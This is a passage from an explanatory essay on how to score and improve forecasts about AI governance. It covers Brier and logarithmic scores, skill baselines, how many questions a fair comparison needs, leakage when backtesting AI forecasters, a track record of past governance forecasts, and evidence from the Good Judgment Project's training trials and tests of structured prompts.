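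The jump from 8% to 82% after an attack is far larger than the one in the Metaculus workshop, where a moderate catastrophe raised the chance of limits on computing power from 10% to 30%. Le and colleagues describe their figures as scenario estimates and say the ordering and the shifts between conditions matter rather than the exact values. They didn't assign probabilities to the conditions, so the figures can't be combined into an overall forecast, and there are no outcomes to score them against.

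The exact values are also hard to trust because the table's ten entries contain only five different numbers, all ending in 2 or 8. The model seems to default to a few numbers, so a difference between 72% and 82% may mean very little.

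## Scoring governance forecasts

A forecaster can get a low Brier score without knowing much. Suppose she had given each of the 558 AI bills in Congress a 2% chance of becoming law. If we count the pending bills as failures, 14 passed, and her average score would be 0.0245. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, about ten times worse. But her forecasts would have been useless to a company that wanted to know which bills to prepare for, because she gave every bill the same chance.

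### When most answers are "no"

The skill score corrects for easy questions by comparing the forecaster with a baseline:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average score / baseline's average score)

A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who only matches the baseline gets 0, and one who does worse than the baseline gets a negative score. For the AI bills, the natural baseline is the base rate of 2.5%, which also scores 0.0245, so the forecaster's skill is almost zero.

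The baseline should be the best forecast a planner could get for free. On ForecastBench, that is often a market price. Good Judgment says the benchmark now converts Brier scores to an index on which coin-flip guessing gets 50% and perfect foresight gets 100%. By Dominus's calculation, an entrant who copied the market price would get 70.93, and superforecasters scored only 4.67 points higher. A system that scores 70 therefore looks far better than guessing but is no more accurate than the market price.

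The Brier score also hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. If a second forecaster had given every AI bill a 0.1% chance, her average would have been 0.0250, only 2% worse than the first forecaster's. The logarithmic score separates them more clearly. It is

−ln(q)

where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and lower is again better. A bill that passes costs the first forecaster 3.9 and the second 6.9. Over all 558 bills they average 0.118 and 0.174, a difference of nearly 50%. This suits planners who would suffer most from a surprise. The drawback is that one bad miss can outweigh years of good forecasts, and a forecast of 0% for something that happens scores infinity.

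Metaculus uses two versions of the logarithmic score. The baseline score is 0 for a forecast of 50% and 100 for a forecast that is certain and right, while the peer score compares forecasters with one another. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) resolved no for its first deadline, the start of 2025. The community's baseline score was 98.2, but its peer score was only 1.0 because nearly everyone had given the same answer.

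Another method splits the Brier score into parts that show why the score is good or bad. The next table applies this method to invented forecasts of six real outcomes from 2026.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ratifies the Council of Europe convention by 30 June | 70% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips by 30 November | 70% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.36 |
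| Affiliates Rule applies again by 30 November | 70% | No | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| Council of Europe convention enters into force by 30 November | 10% | No | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| US allows sales of Nvidia's B30A to China by 30 November | 10% | No | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| States adopt a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 30 November | 10% | No | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Average | | | 0.117 | 0.37 |

Allan Murphy, an American meteorologist, published the standard split in 1973:

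Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate it, the scorer groups questions that received the same forecast. Let fₖ be the forecast in group k, oₖ the share of that group's events that happened, nₖ the number of questions in it, N the total number and o the overall share of events that happened. Then

- calibration error = Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² / N
- resolution = Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)² / N
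- uncertainty = o(1 − o)

Resolution in this sense measures how well the forecaster separated events that happened from events that didn't. It is unrelated to resolution criteria.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forecaster in the table | 0.006 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.117 |
| Always 33% | 0 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Always 2% | 0.098 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.320 |

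Two of the six events happened, so someone who always said 33% would have been perfectly calibrated without indicating which two to expect. Always saying 2% looked excellent on bills but does badly here, and its resolution is zero in both cases. The first forecaster's advantage comes almost entirely from resolution. Her skill score is 51% against a baseline of always saying 20%.

With only six questions, luck could easily produce such a result, so this example just illustrates the arithmetic. The split also fails if every forecast is different, because each question then forms its own group and resolution looks perfect regardless of the forecasts. In practice, the scorer has to combine similar forecasts, such as everything from 5% to 15%, and needs dozens of questions in each group.

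### Scoring forecasts with branches

Only one branch of a forecast comes true. In the earlier example of a US–China agreement, suppose progress is fast, no incident occurs, and the two countries sign nothing by the end of 2029.

| Branch | Chance of the branch | Chance of an agreement within it | What happened | Score for the agreement forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe AI incident | 20% | 15% | Did not occur | Void |
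| No incident, fast progress | 50% | 5% | Occurred, no agreement | 0.0025 |
| No incident, slow progress | 30% | 2% | Did not occur | Void |

The 15% and the 2% are void because nobody will ever know what would have happened in those branches. The branch probabilities need their own score, which is the sum of the squared errors over all three:

(0.2 − 0)² + (0.5 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.38

Giving each of the three outcomes a one-third chance would have scored 0.67, so the forecaster did better than an even guess. This version of the Brier score runs from 0 to 2, so it shouldn't be averaged with the 0.0025, which is on a scale from 0 to 1. Logarithmic scores can be added together. The branch scores −ln(0.5), or 0.69, and the agreement forecast scores −ln(0.95), or 0.05. Their sum equals the score for giving a 47.5% chance to the combination of fast progress, no incident and no agreement.

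The overall forecast is also worth scoring, because otherwise a forecaster isn't penalized for a careless probability in a branch that doesn't come true. If the forecaster had written 90% instead of 15% in the incident branch, her score for the agreement forecast would still be 0.0025. But her overall probability would have been 21.1% instead of 6.1%, and its score would have worsened from 0.004 to 0.045.

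Metaculus ran a conditional question of this kind, *US-China AI Treaty?*, in which 11 forecasters gave a treaty a 1% chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and 5% if it did not. The condition came true and no treaty followed, so the 1% scored 0.0001 and Metaculus annulled the 5%. The result provides no evidence for the forecasters' claim that a ban or forced sale would make a treaty less likely, because a forecast of 1% in both branches would have received the same score.

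### How many questions are enough

To compare two forecasters fairly, a scorer gives them the same questions and looks at the difference between their Brier scores on each one. If d is the average gap she wants to detect and s is the standard deviation of the differences, she needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)²

independent questions. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists. With s = 0.10 and d = 0.01, the answer is 7.84 × 100, or roughly 780 questions. The first section's figure of 250 was for a gap of twice its standard error, which a test would detect only about half the time.

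Detecting a larger gap of 0.05 takes only about 31 questions, so a short test can identify a very poor forecaster, though it can't rank two good ones. Conditional forecasts need more questions. If a condition has a one-in-five chance of coming true, testing forecasts that depend on it takes five times as many, or about 3,900 for the smaller gap.

Few programmes come near these numbers. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public programme that has now closed, scored 298 questions on geopolitics, technology and policy over seven seasons. Even if all of them had been independent and about AI governance, that would have been enough to reliably detect only a gap of about 0.016 or more. Dominus found that the median superforecaster beat the market price on ForecastBench by 0.0173, but the 95% interval ran from 0.0016 to 0.0354, so the true advantage could be large or close to zero.

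Governance questions are also correlated. Whether Nvidia gets a licence, whether China admits the chips and whether the trade truce survives all depend on relations between Washington and Beijing, so a forecaster who misjudges those relations will be wrong several times at once. If questions come in groups of m, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of r, the required number rises by a factor of

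1 + (m − 1)r

If questions come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the number needed rises by a factor of 3.7, from 780 to about 2,900. Asking 20 more questions about the same summit adds little information. Questions about Brazil's AI law or a standards body would add more, even if the forecaster's client cares less about them.

### Distant and disputed outcomes

Some outcomes stay secret for years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, a project with Metaculus, asked whether the United States or China would build a neural network into its nuclear command systems before 2028, "according to publicly available information as of 2038". The ten-year wait allows time for secret information to become public, but it also means that forecasters will get no feedback on their accuracy until long after it would have been useful.

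Other outcomes are public but open to dispute. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation*, the criteria for "substantive" AI regulation included binding requirements and excluded executive orders, research funding and general privacy laws. The organisers would decide any case the criteria didn't cover according to the "spirit" of the question. A panel can make such decisions more credible if, before anyone forecasts, the organisers name its members, its voting rule and the evidence it may use. Its members should not be forecasting the same question. But forecasters then have to predict the panel's decision as well as the event itself, so a 30% forecast may partly reflect doubts about how the panel will decide.

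In its regular survey of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute explicitly asks panelists to predict other people's views. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030. On average, they expected 23% to choose rapid progress. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out the error, and the institute has since corrected its report.

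A predicted share of votes and a probability can be very different. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose that description if it is right, and 20% to choose it even if it is wrong. Her expected share is

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32%

Another expert might be certain that progress won't be rapid but give the same answer because she expects 32% of the panel to misjudge it. We therefore can't infer either expert's belief from the 32%. Some respondents may also have misread the question and given a probability anyway, and the corrected wording can't fix that.

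The institute's reason for asking this way is sound, since people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes. A governance survey could get the same benefit without the confusion by asking two questions and scoring only the second. The first would ask for the probability that the United States and China have a working AI safety body in 2030, and the second would ask what share of a named panel will say that they do.

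For outcomes too distant even for this, organisers can pay forecasters now for predicting the median forecast of another skilled group. This method, called reciprocal scoring, encourages careful work only if the other group is careful too, and it rewards both groups for making the same mistake. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy* found that superforecasters and subject experts had both underestimated AI progress. If each group had been paid to predict the other's answers, neither would have had a reason to correct that error.

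### Testing on past events

Waiting for outcomes takes years, so researchers often use backtesting, in which an AI system forecasts past events as if they had not happened yet. Backtesting fails if the system has access to the answer, as GPS-Bench's bill summaries showed. A model may have learned the outcome in training, and telling it to ignore everything after a cutoff date doesn't work because, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models can't reliably judge which of their knowledge was available on that date. The paper's method splits a model's written reasoning into claims, checks the date of each, and measures how much those from after the cutoff influenced the forecast. It can only check what the model writes down, so a model that remembers an outcome without mentioning it might still pass.

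Search engines can leak answers even when a tester sets a cut-off date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search that returned an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College. The article was relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021, though it didn't reveal an outcome. Similarly, a sudden group of articles about cloud computing and Chinese companies could lead a model to predict a rule on remote access.

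The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose a tester in December 2026 asks a model to imagine that it is 2024 and forecast whether the United States will restrict remote access to AI chips before 2030. The tester can score this question only because the rule already exists, since a "no" could not be confirmed until 2030. A model that guesses the test is taking place before 2030 can therefore infer that the answer is "yes". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends using only questions for which the tester could already confirm every possible answer. A deadline of 30 November 2026 would work in this example.

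People have the same problem in a milder form. Someone who followed the H200 case can't reliably reconstruct what they would have forecast in December 2025, so their score should count only forecasts they wrote down and dated at the time.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can defeat itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an export rule has a 60% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, but companies lobby harder the more likely they think it is. If f is a widely read forecast, the chance of the rule becomes

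p = 0.6 − 0.3f

A forecaster who publishes 60% will lower the true chance to 42% and score worse, even though her analysis was right. Only a forecast of 46% stays accurate once published, because the resulting true chance is also 46% (p = f).

Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. A government may ratify the Council of Europe's convention only if it expects others to do so. Suppose publishing a forecast below 40% leaves the chance of entry into force at 10%, while publishing a higher one raises it to 80%. Forecasts of 10% and 80% would then both be accurate, and no scoring rule could determine which the forecaster should have given.

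A forecaster can keep her forecast from influencing the outcome by sealing it, for example by depositing a dated copy that nobody opens until the question closes. This makes the score fair but the forecast useless to the public. If she wants to warn people, she should publish it and accept that a successful warning may score badly. She could also say what she would expect if nobody acted on the warning, though nobody can score that forecast if people do act. Most published AI governance forecasts have probably had little influence so far, since many come from a few dozen people on a website. Their influence would grow if governments began to rely on them.

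### The record so far

No organisation appears to have systematically compiled and scored AI governance forecasts. Metaculus analysed its own resolved questions on AI in general and found an average Brier score of 0.207 for yes-or-no questions, 17% better than always forecasting 50%. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's professional forecasters beat its crowd in 2024, according to *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview*, but that result covers many subjects, not just AI governance.

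Individual questions give some idea of how forecasters have done. Several concerned the EU's AI Act, a law that regulates AI across the bloc. Metaculus' *Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act* (2023) covered an early stage. Beck, Aldred and Morrison (2023) asked in *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* whether the law would cover general models such as those behind chatbots. Good Judgment Open's *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023) set a deadline for publishing the final text in the EU's official journal. On export controls, Aldred's *Will the US restrict Chinese AI developers' access to US cloud compute* (2024) had a deadline of the end of 2024. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* covered chips, cloud access and AI models between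 May and December 2025, and excluded measures aimed at a single country.

The table gives a late or final crowd forecast for each, together with the questions on a federal AI law and a US–China treaty.

| Question | Source | Forecast | Outcome | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Parliament adopts its mandate by 16 June 2023 | Metaculus | 62% | Yes | 0.1444 |
| AI Act regulates foundation models | Beck and colleagues | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
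| AI Act published by 25 May 2024 | Good Judgment Open | 16% | No | 0.0256 |
| US restricts Chinese developers' cloud access before 2025 | Aldred | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| US and China join an AI treaty before 2025 | Metaculus | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| New broad US export controls, May–December 2025 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| US federal law regulating AI before 2026 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 1% | No | 0.0001 |

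The average Brier score of 0.025 would be outstanding for forecasts made early enough to use in planning, but these were made shortly before the questions closed, when the answer is often obvious. The initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025) shows that on 9 May 2025 the crowd gave new export controls about a 55% chance, which would have scored 0.30 instead of 0.0025. The initiative's records indicate that the forecast for a federal law was about 4% at the start of that month. Using those two earlier forecasts raises the average for all seven questions to 0.068, and using early forecasts for the other five might raise their scores too. A fair record would score every question at a fixed time, such as six months before its deadline, or average its scores over the whole time it was open.

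The seven questions are examples, not a random sample, and two of the three about the AI Act were asked when its passage was already well advanced. Most of the forecasters' confident predictions were that large changes would not happen soon, and these were right. The answer to the cloud question depended on its deadline, because the United States restricted remote access for Chinese companies less than two years after the question closed.

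Forecasts did less well on decisions that depended on the new administration in Washington. In early 2025 a small play-money market let people bet on whether Trump would broadly keep Biden's AI Diffusion Rule through July. The price was 66% in an early copy of *Will Trump broadly maintain the January 2025 AI diffusion export controls?*, and the market resolved no. That forecast would have scored 0.44, though a few bets can move such a market. On a Good Judgment Open (2025) workshop question, the crowd gave a 51% chance that the United States and China would reach an agreement on tariffs or export controls before 25 July 2025. The two countries reached one by 11 June, but a joint statement, which is far less than a treaty, was enough to meet the criteria.

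Date forecasts need different scores. *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* (Schoenegger, 2021) asked Metaculus forecasters for the date of the law's adoption. The community's last forecast was 30 May 2024, and the law passed on 21 May. The question had opened in December 2021, but the community made this final forecast after most of the legislative process was over, which makes the nine-day error less impressive.

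Forecasts of AI progress have a better-documented record, because researchers can check benchmark results and company revenue every year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey of such forecasts for 2025. A similar annual survey for governance, with perhaps 50 questions on laws, licences and treaties in many countries, would take over a decade to reach 780 questions, but large errors would become apparent much sooner.

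### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems automating AI research and becoming superintelligent within about three years. Unusually, the project has publicly checked its own predictions. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that the predicted quantities were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability, was much slower than predicted, with the best model scoring 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of 85%.

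The 65% is an average over categories, chosen because seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at roughly 70–90%, but it excluded some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. The higher figure is therefore weak evidence that progress had caught up with the scenario.

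The 2025 grading contains almost nothing about governments. The August update has one clear miss. In the scenario, the Chinese state brings the country's AI projects together by mid-2026 and prioritizes acquiring computing power. The update says that its authors "aren't China experts" but would probably have heard if this had happened. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had earlier made the opposite error, predicting a government action too late. In 2021 he expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes.

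A pace of 65% means little for such decisions, because a government doesn't nationalise an industry by steady degrees. Nor can anyone calculate a Brier score for an event to which the story gives no probability. Eli Lifland, another co-author, said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they had tried to describe the most likely course of government involvement in broad terms, but expected many details to be wrong. He also explained why they didn't choose the most likely event at every step. If something extreme has a 3% chance of happening each month, a story that always picks the most likely event will never include it, even though it has a 67% chance of happening at least once in three years. A good scenario should therefore contain some unlikely events, and grading each one separately will make the scenario look worse than it is.

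Since August, the group has estimated when AI milestones would arrive if development went as fast as technically feasible, with no intervention to slow it down. This makes its forecasts clearer, but they can no longer be used to test the view of FutureSearch's forecasters, who had expected slower progress than *AI 2027* partly because they thought governments would intervene. The scenario's largest governance prediction, a deal between the United States and China over their AI systems, is still unresolved. The deal happens in both of the scenario's endings, and Lifland recalls its date as 2028.

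## Whether structured steps improve accuracy

To test whether a step such as listing background conditions makes forecasts more accurate, researchers must have some forecasters take it and others skip it, then score both groups on the same questions. Psychologists have run such trials on questions about wars, changes of leader and international negotiations. None of the trials below concerned AI governance, so someone forecasting an AI treaty has to judge how far the results apply.

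### The Good Judgment Project's training trials

The largest trials were part of forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based groups competed on accuracy, and the winner, the Good Judgment Project, ran experiments on its own volunteers. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the first two years, which covered 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012.

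In the first year, the project randomly assigned 1,593 people to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each module took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught forecasters to imagine more possible futures, use decision trees, and avoid predicting too much change or giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) adds that it covered questioning assumptions and identifying the main causes of an event, so it is the closest training in these trials to stating background conditions. Probability training taught forecasters to look for reference classes, average several estimates, extend existing trends and watch for overconfidence.

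The groups trained in probability and in scenarios both beat the untrained group, and probability training helped more (p = .026). The table averages the Brier scores of people who worked alone, people who could see the crowd's forecasts, and teams. The scores are half the published ones, to match the scale in the first section.

| Training | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
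|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.213 | 0.187 | 0.138 |
| Scenarios | 0.193 | 0.185 | 0.135 |
| Probability | 0.185 | 0.167 | 0.118 |

Scenario training lowered the score by 9% in the first week but only 1–2% later, while probability training lowered it by 11–14% throughout. Perhaps imagining alternatives helps most when there is little news to react to. The pattern is only suggestive, because people chose which questions to answer and these averages don't correct for that.

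Chang and colleagues found no difference between the two kinds of training among the 384 individual forecasters who had each answered more than 30 first-year questions. Probability training improved their scores by 10% and scenario training by 11%, in both cases from about 0.21 to 0.19. The advantage of probability training therefore depends on which forecasters are counted.

The gap also rests on only 85 questions. Mellers and colleagues calculated the p-value by treating the forecasters as a sample, so it is evidence that other people would probably show the same gap on those questions, but much weaker evidence about other questions. The benefit of training as a whole is better supported, because it reappeared on new questions in each of the next three years, with gains of 12%, 6% and 7%. From the second year, however, the project combined the two modules into one, so we can't tell how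 much of those later gains came from scenarios and how much from base rates.

Working in teams helped more than training did. In the second year, untrained people working alone scored 0.195 in the middle two weeks of a question, where lower is better, and trained people working alone scored 0.18. Untrained teams scored 0.16 and trained teams 0.14. Teams of superforecasters scored 0.095, but the project had picked them for their first-year results, so their score reflects their ability as well as teamwork.

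Forecasters with good habits can still score badly when something unexpected happens. One question asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a period of that length, and lowered their forecasts as the months passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored 0.72, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone.

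### Habits that went with better scores

Training covers many habits at once. To find out which ones mattered, Chang and colleagues gave trained forecasters in the fourth year a list of ten principles and asked them to tick the ones they had used in their written explanations. The forecasters ticked at least one principle in 4,627 explanations.

Only one principle, using comparison classes (also called reference classes), was associated with significantly better scores. The 580 forecasts explained this way averaged a standardised score of 0.17, where lower is better. Trained forecasters who ticked no principles averaged 0.37, and untrained forecasters averaged 0.49. Two principles, considering other perspectives and reviewing past mistakes, were associated with worse scores. The latter is probably because people review mistakes after a bad forecast.

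The results for political principles are less encouraging. Knowing the powerful actors and what they want made no significant difference (p = .68), nor did thinking about "wildcards", such as accidents and other shocks (p = .60). Thinking about wildcards is the principle most like adding a branch for a severe AI incident. But forecasters chose which principles to use, and their choices may have affected the results. For example, forecasters who look up base rates may be more careful in other ways, and those who write about wildcards may do so only when they lack better evidence.

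Persistence is also associated with accuracy. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants in the same tournament. According to *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026), its main result was that the best predictors of accuracy were how often people updated their forecasts and how long they spent thinking about each question. Superforecasters made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams.

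Part of this advantage comes from later forecasts using later news. Mellers and colleagues checked whether timing also explained the benefit of training, and found that trained people still did better after adjusting for when they made their first forecast and how often they revised it.

### When scenarios inflate probabilities

Earlier experiments by Philip Tetlock, one of the Good Judgment Project's leaders, suggest that thinking through scenarios can make forecasts worse. According to Econlib's discussion of his 2005 book, he asked political experts to imagine different ways Canada might break up or Japan's economy might develop. Before the exercise, their probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. The experts' accuracy fell because they had raised their probabilities for events that did not happen.

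This happens because experts give each scenario their full attention in turn. An expert who pictures Quebec leaving Canada, then Alberta drifting towards the United States, finds each story plausible and gives it a probability, but forgets to lower the probabilities of other outcomes. Adding detail makes a story easier to believe but cannot make it more likely, since the chance that Quebec leaves and Alberta drifts away can't exceed the chance that Quebec leaves.

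The experts most affected were specialists whom Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas. Foxes are usually better forecasters than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, but hedgehogs avoided this error because they dismissed the odd scenarios. Tetlock and Lebow, in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, similarly found that experts with strong theoretical commitments were more likely to reject claims that history had nearly turned out differently. Well-read, open-minded specialists on US–China relations should therefore be among the most careful when writing scenarios about an AI agreement.

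The obvious remedy is to make the probabilities add up to 100%, but how the forecaster does this matters. The next table uses invented numbers for US–China agreements on AI by the end of 2029, with the same inflated total as in the Canadian exercise.

| Outcome | Before writing scenarios | After | After, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 90% | 85% | 54% |
| Agreement on one narrow risk | 8% | 48% | 30% |
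| Agreement limiting AI training | 2% | 25% | 16% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

Dividing every number by 1.58 makes the total 100% but doesn't remove the distortion. The forecaster still gives an agreement on training a 16% chance, eight times her original figure, and her probability of no agreement has fallen to 54% for no good reason. If there is no agreement, her squared errors add up to 0.02 for the first set of forecasts, 0.32 for the second and 0.33 for the rescaled set, so rescaling makes her score slightly worse.

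Enforcing the total while forecasting works better. A forecaster who wants to raise the narrow agreement from 8% to 48% then has to say which other outcome loses 40 points, and why. In a forecast with branches, the rule applies to the branch probabilities. The forecasts inside the branches, such as the 15%, 5% and 2% in the earlier example, don't need to add up to a particular total.

This may explain why scenario training helped in the tournament while Tetlock's exercise did harm, since the training included the 100% rule and a warning about predicting too much change. The Good Judgment Project didn't test the training without them, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. The rule also helps less on yes-or-no questions, because someone who has just imagined three routes to a treaty can put "yes" too high and still have the two probabilities add up to 100%.

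### Splitting a question into parts

Another way to add structure is to split a question into parts, as the forecasts built from stages and branches in earlier sections do. Mellers and colleagues list this among the promising ways to improve judgement. They cite a 1978 study by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein of fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways something can go wrong. It found that people's probabilities depend on how the diagram presents the problem. Someone who divides "severe AI incident" into cyberattacks, engineered diseases, power failures and military accidents may therefore arrive at a higher total probability than someone who considers it as a whole, even if both know the same facts.

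The tournament doesn't settle whether splitting helps, because scenario training taught decision trees together with several other habits. Some arithmetic does suggest when it should. Suppose a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of n stages, and her errors on the stages are independent and about equally large. If σ is the typical error of one stage on a logarithmic scale, the typical error of the product is

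σ√n

Splitting a question into n stages therefore helps only if the forecaster's typical error on each stage, measured on a log scale, is less than 1/√n of her error on the whole question. If her direct guesses are typically wrong by a factor of three, splitting the question into three stages helps only if she can estimate each stage to within a factor of about 1.9.

Estimating each stage's probability accurately is easy when most stages are nearly certain, but much harder when every stage is unlikely and unprecedented. In the earlier treaty example, a forecaster who gave an 80% chance of adoption and a 90% chance of enough signatures couldn't have been far too low on either, so nearly all the possible error lay in the 30% chance of ratification. The errors may also be in the same direction. A forecaster who overestimates each of three probabilities by a tenth will overestimate the final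 probability by about a third.

### A Bayesian network for geopolitical forecasts

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows link variables, and each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. It seems well suited to forecasts with background conditions, since a forecaster could draw arrows from "AI incident" and "fast progress" to "agreement". Martin's manuscript, submitted to a journal in January 2026, tests Bayesian networks on geopolitical forecasts but uses them for a different purpose.

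Martin took 694,442 forecasts by 9,480 people on 303 yes-or-no questions from all four years of the Good Judgment tournaments. His networks estimated whether an event would happen from up to four facts about a single forecast:

- the probability the person gave
- how far it was from the crowd's forecast
- how many days remained before the question closed
- how accurate the person had been so far

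One type of network used an algorithm to look for links among these facts, while a simpler type treated them as unlinked. Martin compared both with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and with a single crowd forecast that gave more weight to accurate people and frequent updaters, left out the oldest forecasts, and extremised the average by a factor of 1.5.

He measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a method gives a higher number to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

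| Method | Best AUC |
|---|---|
| Weighted crowd forecast | 0.985 |
| Network with learned links | 0.940 |
| Network without links | 0.940 |
| Logistic regression | 0.839 |

Martin had expected the linked network to beat the crowd forecast, but it did worse, and the links did not improve its accuracy. He suggests that the crowd forecast already contained most of the useful information, and that sorting continuous numbers into a few categories lost some of it. The networks were also limited because they received the distance from the crowd's forecast but not its direction. If a forecast of 40% was 20 points from the crowd's, the crowd's forecast could have been 20% or 60%.

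AUC depends only on how a method ranks events, so extremising, which pushes every crowd forecast away from 50% by the same formula, can't change it. The AUC of 0.985 therefore reflects the weighting and averaging, and isn't evidence that extremising improves accuracy.

Martin's result is a good reason to combine people's forecasts with a weighted average rather than a more complicated method. It provides little evidence about networks of causes, because his variables describe forecasts rather than the world. Nobody has 303 resolved questions about AI agreements to estimate such a network's probability tables from, so a governance forecaster would have to fill them in by judgement. The network would then do the same arithmetic as the table of branches in the earlier example.

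### Telling AI models what the future holds

*What If TSF* (Jang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether AI models forecast better when given a description of future conditions. It used 114 cases built from natural gas prices, the value of the dollar and opinion polls for political parties. In each case, a model received 24 past values and some general background, and predicted the next 20 values. It then repeated the forecast with a short description of conditions during the forecast period, such as changes in supply.

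| Model or system | Reduction in squared error with the true scenario | Cases in which the scenario helped |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.2% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11.3% | 60.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.9% | 65.5% |
| DoubleCast | 13.4% | 66.1% |
| MoiraiAgent | 13.3% | 67.3% |

The last two are systems built to combine text with numerical forecasting. Each model failed to improve in about a third of cases or more, even when given a true description of what was coming. The language models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones might use the information better.

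A real forecaster wouldn't have these scenarios, because the researchers wrote them from sources covering the period the models had to predict. It is like telling someone in 2026 whether a severe AI incident will happen in 2028. The researchers also chose cases in which three forecasting models that saw only past numbers had all missed in the same direction, so outside information was especially likely to matter. The 7–15% therefore estimates how much it helps to know the true branch in favourable cases. In the invented US–China example, where an agreement was unlikely in every branch, the same knowledge improved the expected score by only about 4%.

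Jang and colleagues also gave the models altered scenarios that had not occurred. These have no correct answer, so the researchers checked whether forecasts changed in sensible ways. GPT-4o moved its forecast in the expected direction in 88% of tests, and reacted more strongly to a stronger version of the same scenario in 74%. GPT-4o left its forecast roughly unchanged in 85% of tests with irrelevant scenarios. DoubleCast did so in only 66%, even though it gained almost as much as GPT-4o from true scenarios.

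Someone who asks an AI system to fill in a table of branches could use the last check too. If the system's probability of a US–China agreement changes noticeably when she adds a condition about the result of a football tournament, she shouldn't trust the change it gives when the condition is an AI incident.

### Structured prompts

Telling a language model to work through certain steps before it answers takes little effort, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn that small samples and leakage undermined some early claims about AI forecasters. Either flaw could also make a prompt look useful when it isn't.

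Lee and colleagues describe one promising technique. The winner of a quarterly Metaculus tournament for bots made its model consider related possibilities alongside the one in the question. For example, if the question was whether a country's economy would first shrink in the autumn, the model also had to consider summer and winter. Like the 100% rule for human forecasters, this keeps the model from giving autumn so high a probability that too little is left for the other seasons. But a winning bot differs from its rivals in many ways, so we can't tell from one tournament how much this step helped it win.

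Yuan and colleagues provide better evidence because they compared the same forecaster with and without their consistency method. In GPS-Bench, however, describing what each actor wanted helped one model and hurt another.

None of these tests isolates the effect of the instruction "state the base rate first". The fourth-year results of the Good Judgment Project make it worth trying, but a model without a good source may invent a base rate and then rely on it. A user can reduce this risk by asking the model to list the past cases it counted and checking a few.

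### The evidence for each step

| Step | Evidence from other forecasting | Evidence on AI governance | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
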